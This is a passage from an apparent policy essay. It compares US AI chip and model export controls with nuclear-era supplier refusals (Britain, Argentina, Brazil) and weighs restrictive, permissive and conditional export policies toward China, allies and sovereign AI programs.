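Miller's evidence suggests that dependence restrained nuclear programs when governments expected the supplier to punish them, and France built its bomb without facing any such threat. The United States has published no penalty for governments that fund a frontier model. A government considering one may still fear an unpublished penalty or a change of policy, and a single license refusal could end its program within a couple of years. American leverage is therefore large but mostly unused, and the fourth premise holds as long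 as that remains true.

### Britain and Argentina after refusal

Even if AI exports encourage national programs, refusing to export may not prevent such programs. Britain's nuclear program is the classic example. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war under an agreement to share the results. In August 1946, the McMahon Act made it illegal to share nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. A small group of ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

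Britain's nuclear ambitions predated the American refusal. Britain had studied the bomb before the Americans took it seriously, and its government had approved a research center and begun planning plutonium production before the act passed. But the refusal strengthened the case for a fully independent program. In 1949 the two governments discussed an arrangement for Britain to give up much of its separate production in exchange for American-made weapons. The talks collapsed in 1950, after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union. If they had succeeded, Britain might have had bombs but little capacity to make them.

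Refusal also slowed Britain down, because its engineers had to work out methods that the Americans already knew. Once Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress changed the law, and cooperation resumed in 1958. Britain had become self-sufficient after the refusal, but it soon depended on the United States again because it adopted American warhead designs and bought American missiles.

In November 1983, Argentina announced it had learned to enrich uranium at a secret plant in Patagonia. Its nuclear agency said it had started the project in 1978 because the United States had cut off enriched uranium for research reactors. The cutoff may not have been the only reason. Argentina had chosen reactors that ran on natural uranium ten years earlier to avoid depending on American fuel. It was also under military rule, and its rival Brazil had just bought an enrichment plant from West Germany.

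Singh and Way date the start of Argentina's weapons program to 1978, the same year as the American law and the enrichment project. Fuhrmann used Argentina to illustrate the effect of accumulated aid, but the timing fits a reaction to refusal at least as well. His count of agreements never falls, even when a supplier withdraws, so his model cannot distinguish countries that kept receiving help from those that lost it.

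The Argentine plant also shows how much refusal can slow a program. It used gaseous diffusion, an old method that needs a lot of electricity, and it never produced enriched uranium at the planned scale. Argentina never acquired a bomb, and its civilian governments later opened the plant to inspection.

Britain and Argentina had both received years of help before they lost it, so they had people who could carry on alone. Brazil lacked such people in 1954, when the United States had Brazil's German centrifuges seized, and it did not make another major attempt at enrichment for some twenty years. Refusal may therefore provoke an independent program mainly in countries that already have the skills, and delay one in countries that do not. This pattern rests on very few cases, and they are a biased selection because histories rarely record countries that were refused and quietly gave up.

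### China under chip controls

China is the largest test case for refusing AI exports. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Here too, the ambition predated the restrictions. China's government set out in 2015 to make more of its own chips, and in 2017 it announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030.

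Good evidence suggests that the export controls slowed Chinese AI. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the laboratory's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Huawei could not make enough chips for the domestic market in 2025. ByteDance and Alibaba used data centers in Malaysia, which they probably would not have done if they could have bought the same chips for use at home. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in the British and American hacking test, although many things besides chips could explain that.

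The evidence that refusal provokes countries to build their own technology concerns chips more than models. In 2024 China created a state semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), its third and largest. In 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Washington still allowed, to protect demand for Chinese ones, which suggests that they expected to be cut off again. The shortage also gave Chinese developers more reason to use chips efficiently. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules.

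The controls probably delayed China's frontier models and sped up the growth of its chip industry. The size of either effect is hard to estimate, because China was subsidizing chips before 2022 and because Chinese developers could still smuggle chips, rent them or buy weaker ones. The November 2026 rule should make the effects easier to estimate because it restricts rentals.

Few other countries could respond as China has, because few have a chip industry to build on. Most would look for another supplier. Winter-Levy reports that while Saudi Arabia could not freely buy American chips, it formed more joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. These deals made the kingdom less dependent on the United States but did not give it a frontier program.

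### Countries that fear a cutoff

Countries can also react to the possibility of a refusal. Chavez argues that much of the interest in sovereign AI is a hedge against Washington changing the rules or exploiting other countries' dependence. European officials talk of a technological "kill switch", and American companies told the Commerce Department that foreign customers want assurances about what happens if the US government interrupts their service. But Chavez also lists motives unrelated to a cutoff, including local languages and economic development, so fear of a cutoff does not explain all of the rapid growth in sovereign AI projects.

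The diffusion rule allows a rough check on whether fear of losing chips leads countries to start frontier programs. The rule put South Korea and Norway in the favored group, while India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates faced caps. Of the five, only South Korea went on to fund a frontier program, even though it had less reason to worry about chips than the capped countries. The comparison is crude, because the rule never took effect and South Korea had stronger AI companies than most, but it counts against the view that chip restrictions were the main cause.

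South Korea had more reason to worry about access to models. Its vice minister said Claude Mythos prompted the frontier program. The proposal came a month after Anthropic withdrew its best models, but the ministry had started consulting companies before the withdrawal, and no official is known to have cited it as a reason. Still, a country that can buy chips freely but cannot count on access to the best models has the means and a motive to train its own. Britain was in a similar position after 1946, with trained scientists but no access to American bombs.

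Open-weight models remain the easier option for governments that want only independence, and CNAS finds that many countries see them as the most practical way to avoid being tied to one vendor. This option may not last, because China, the source of many of the best open models, has drafted export controls that CNAS interprets as a possible move away from open releases.

### Three policies

People who want to export widely argue that the United States could lose its lead. They expect customers who build on American chips and clouds to find it expensive to switch, and those whom Washington turns away to help Chinese companies grow. Winter-Levy gives their favorite precedent, American controls on commercial satellites, which may have strengthened foreign competitors. Their argument is weaker when the buyer owns the cluster, because the buyer then depends on American companies much less than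 when those companies run the service.

People who want to restrict exports think that powerful AI could arrive within a few years and that a short delay would be very valuable. China has few chips to spare for export, so a country that Washington refuses may have no other supplier for now. But the strictest controls would also cover allies, which is a problem for supporters of restriction. The Carnegie Endowment warns that American companies need the electricity available in countries like Canada and Norway, and that Japan and the Netherlands, if restricted, might stop helping to keep chip-making machines out of China.

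Others take a middle position and would export with conditions. The Carnegie Endowment favors a simpler version of the diffusion rule, with more countries in the top group and a clear way for others to join it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to use the exports program for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would make anyway. But conditions work only if officials can negotiate and enforce them and buyers have few other options. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that Washington could manage dozens of separate bargains, and the nuclear record suggests that it would often waive the terms for friendly countries.

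Under a condition modeled on the Emirati nuclear agreement, the buyer would give up training runs above a certain size in exchange for guaranteed access to the best American models. Nuclear suppliers have offered guaranteed fuel for decades with little success, which Cleary attributes mostly to the ample supply already on the open market. Money can't guarantee access to a frontier model that Washington decides to withhold, so a guarantee would be worth more to an AI buyer than it was to a reactor owner. As of February 2026, however, the White House had not assured anyone of uninterrupted access, according to Chavez.
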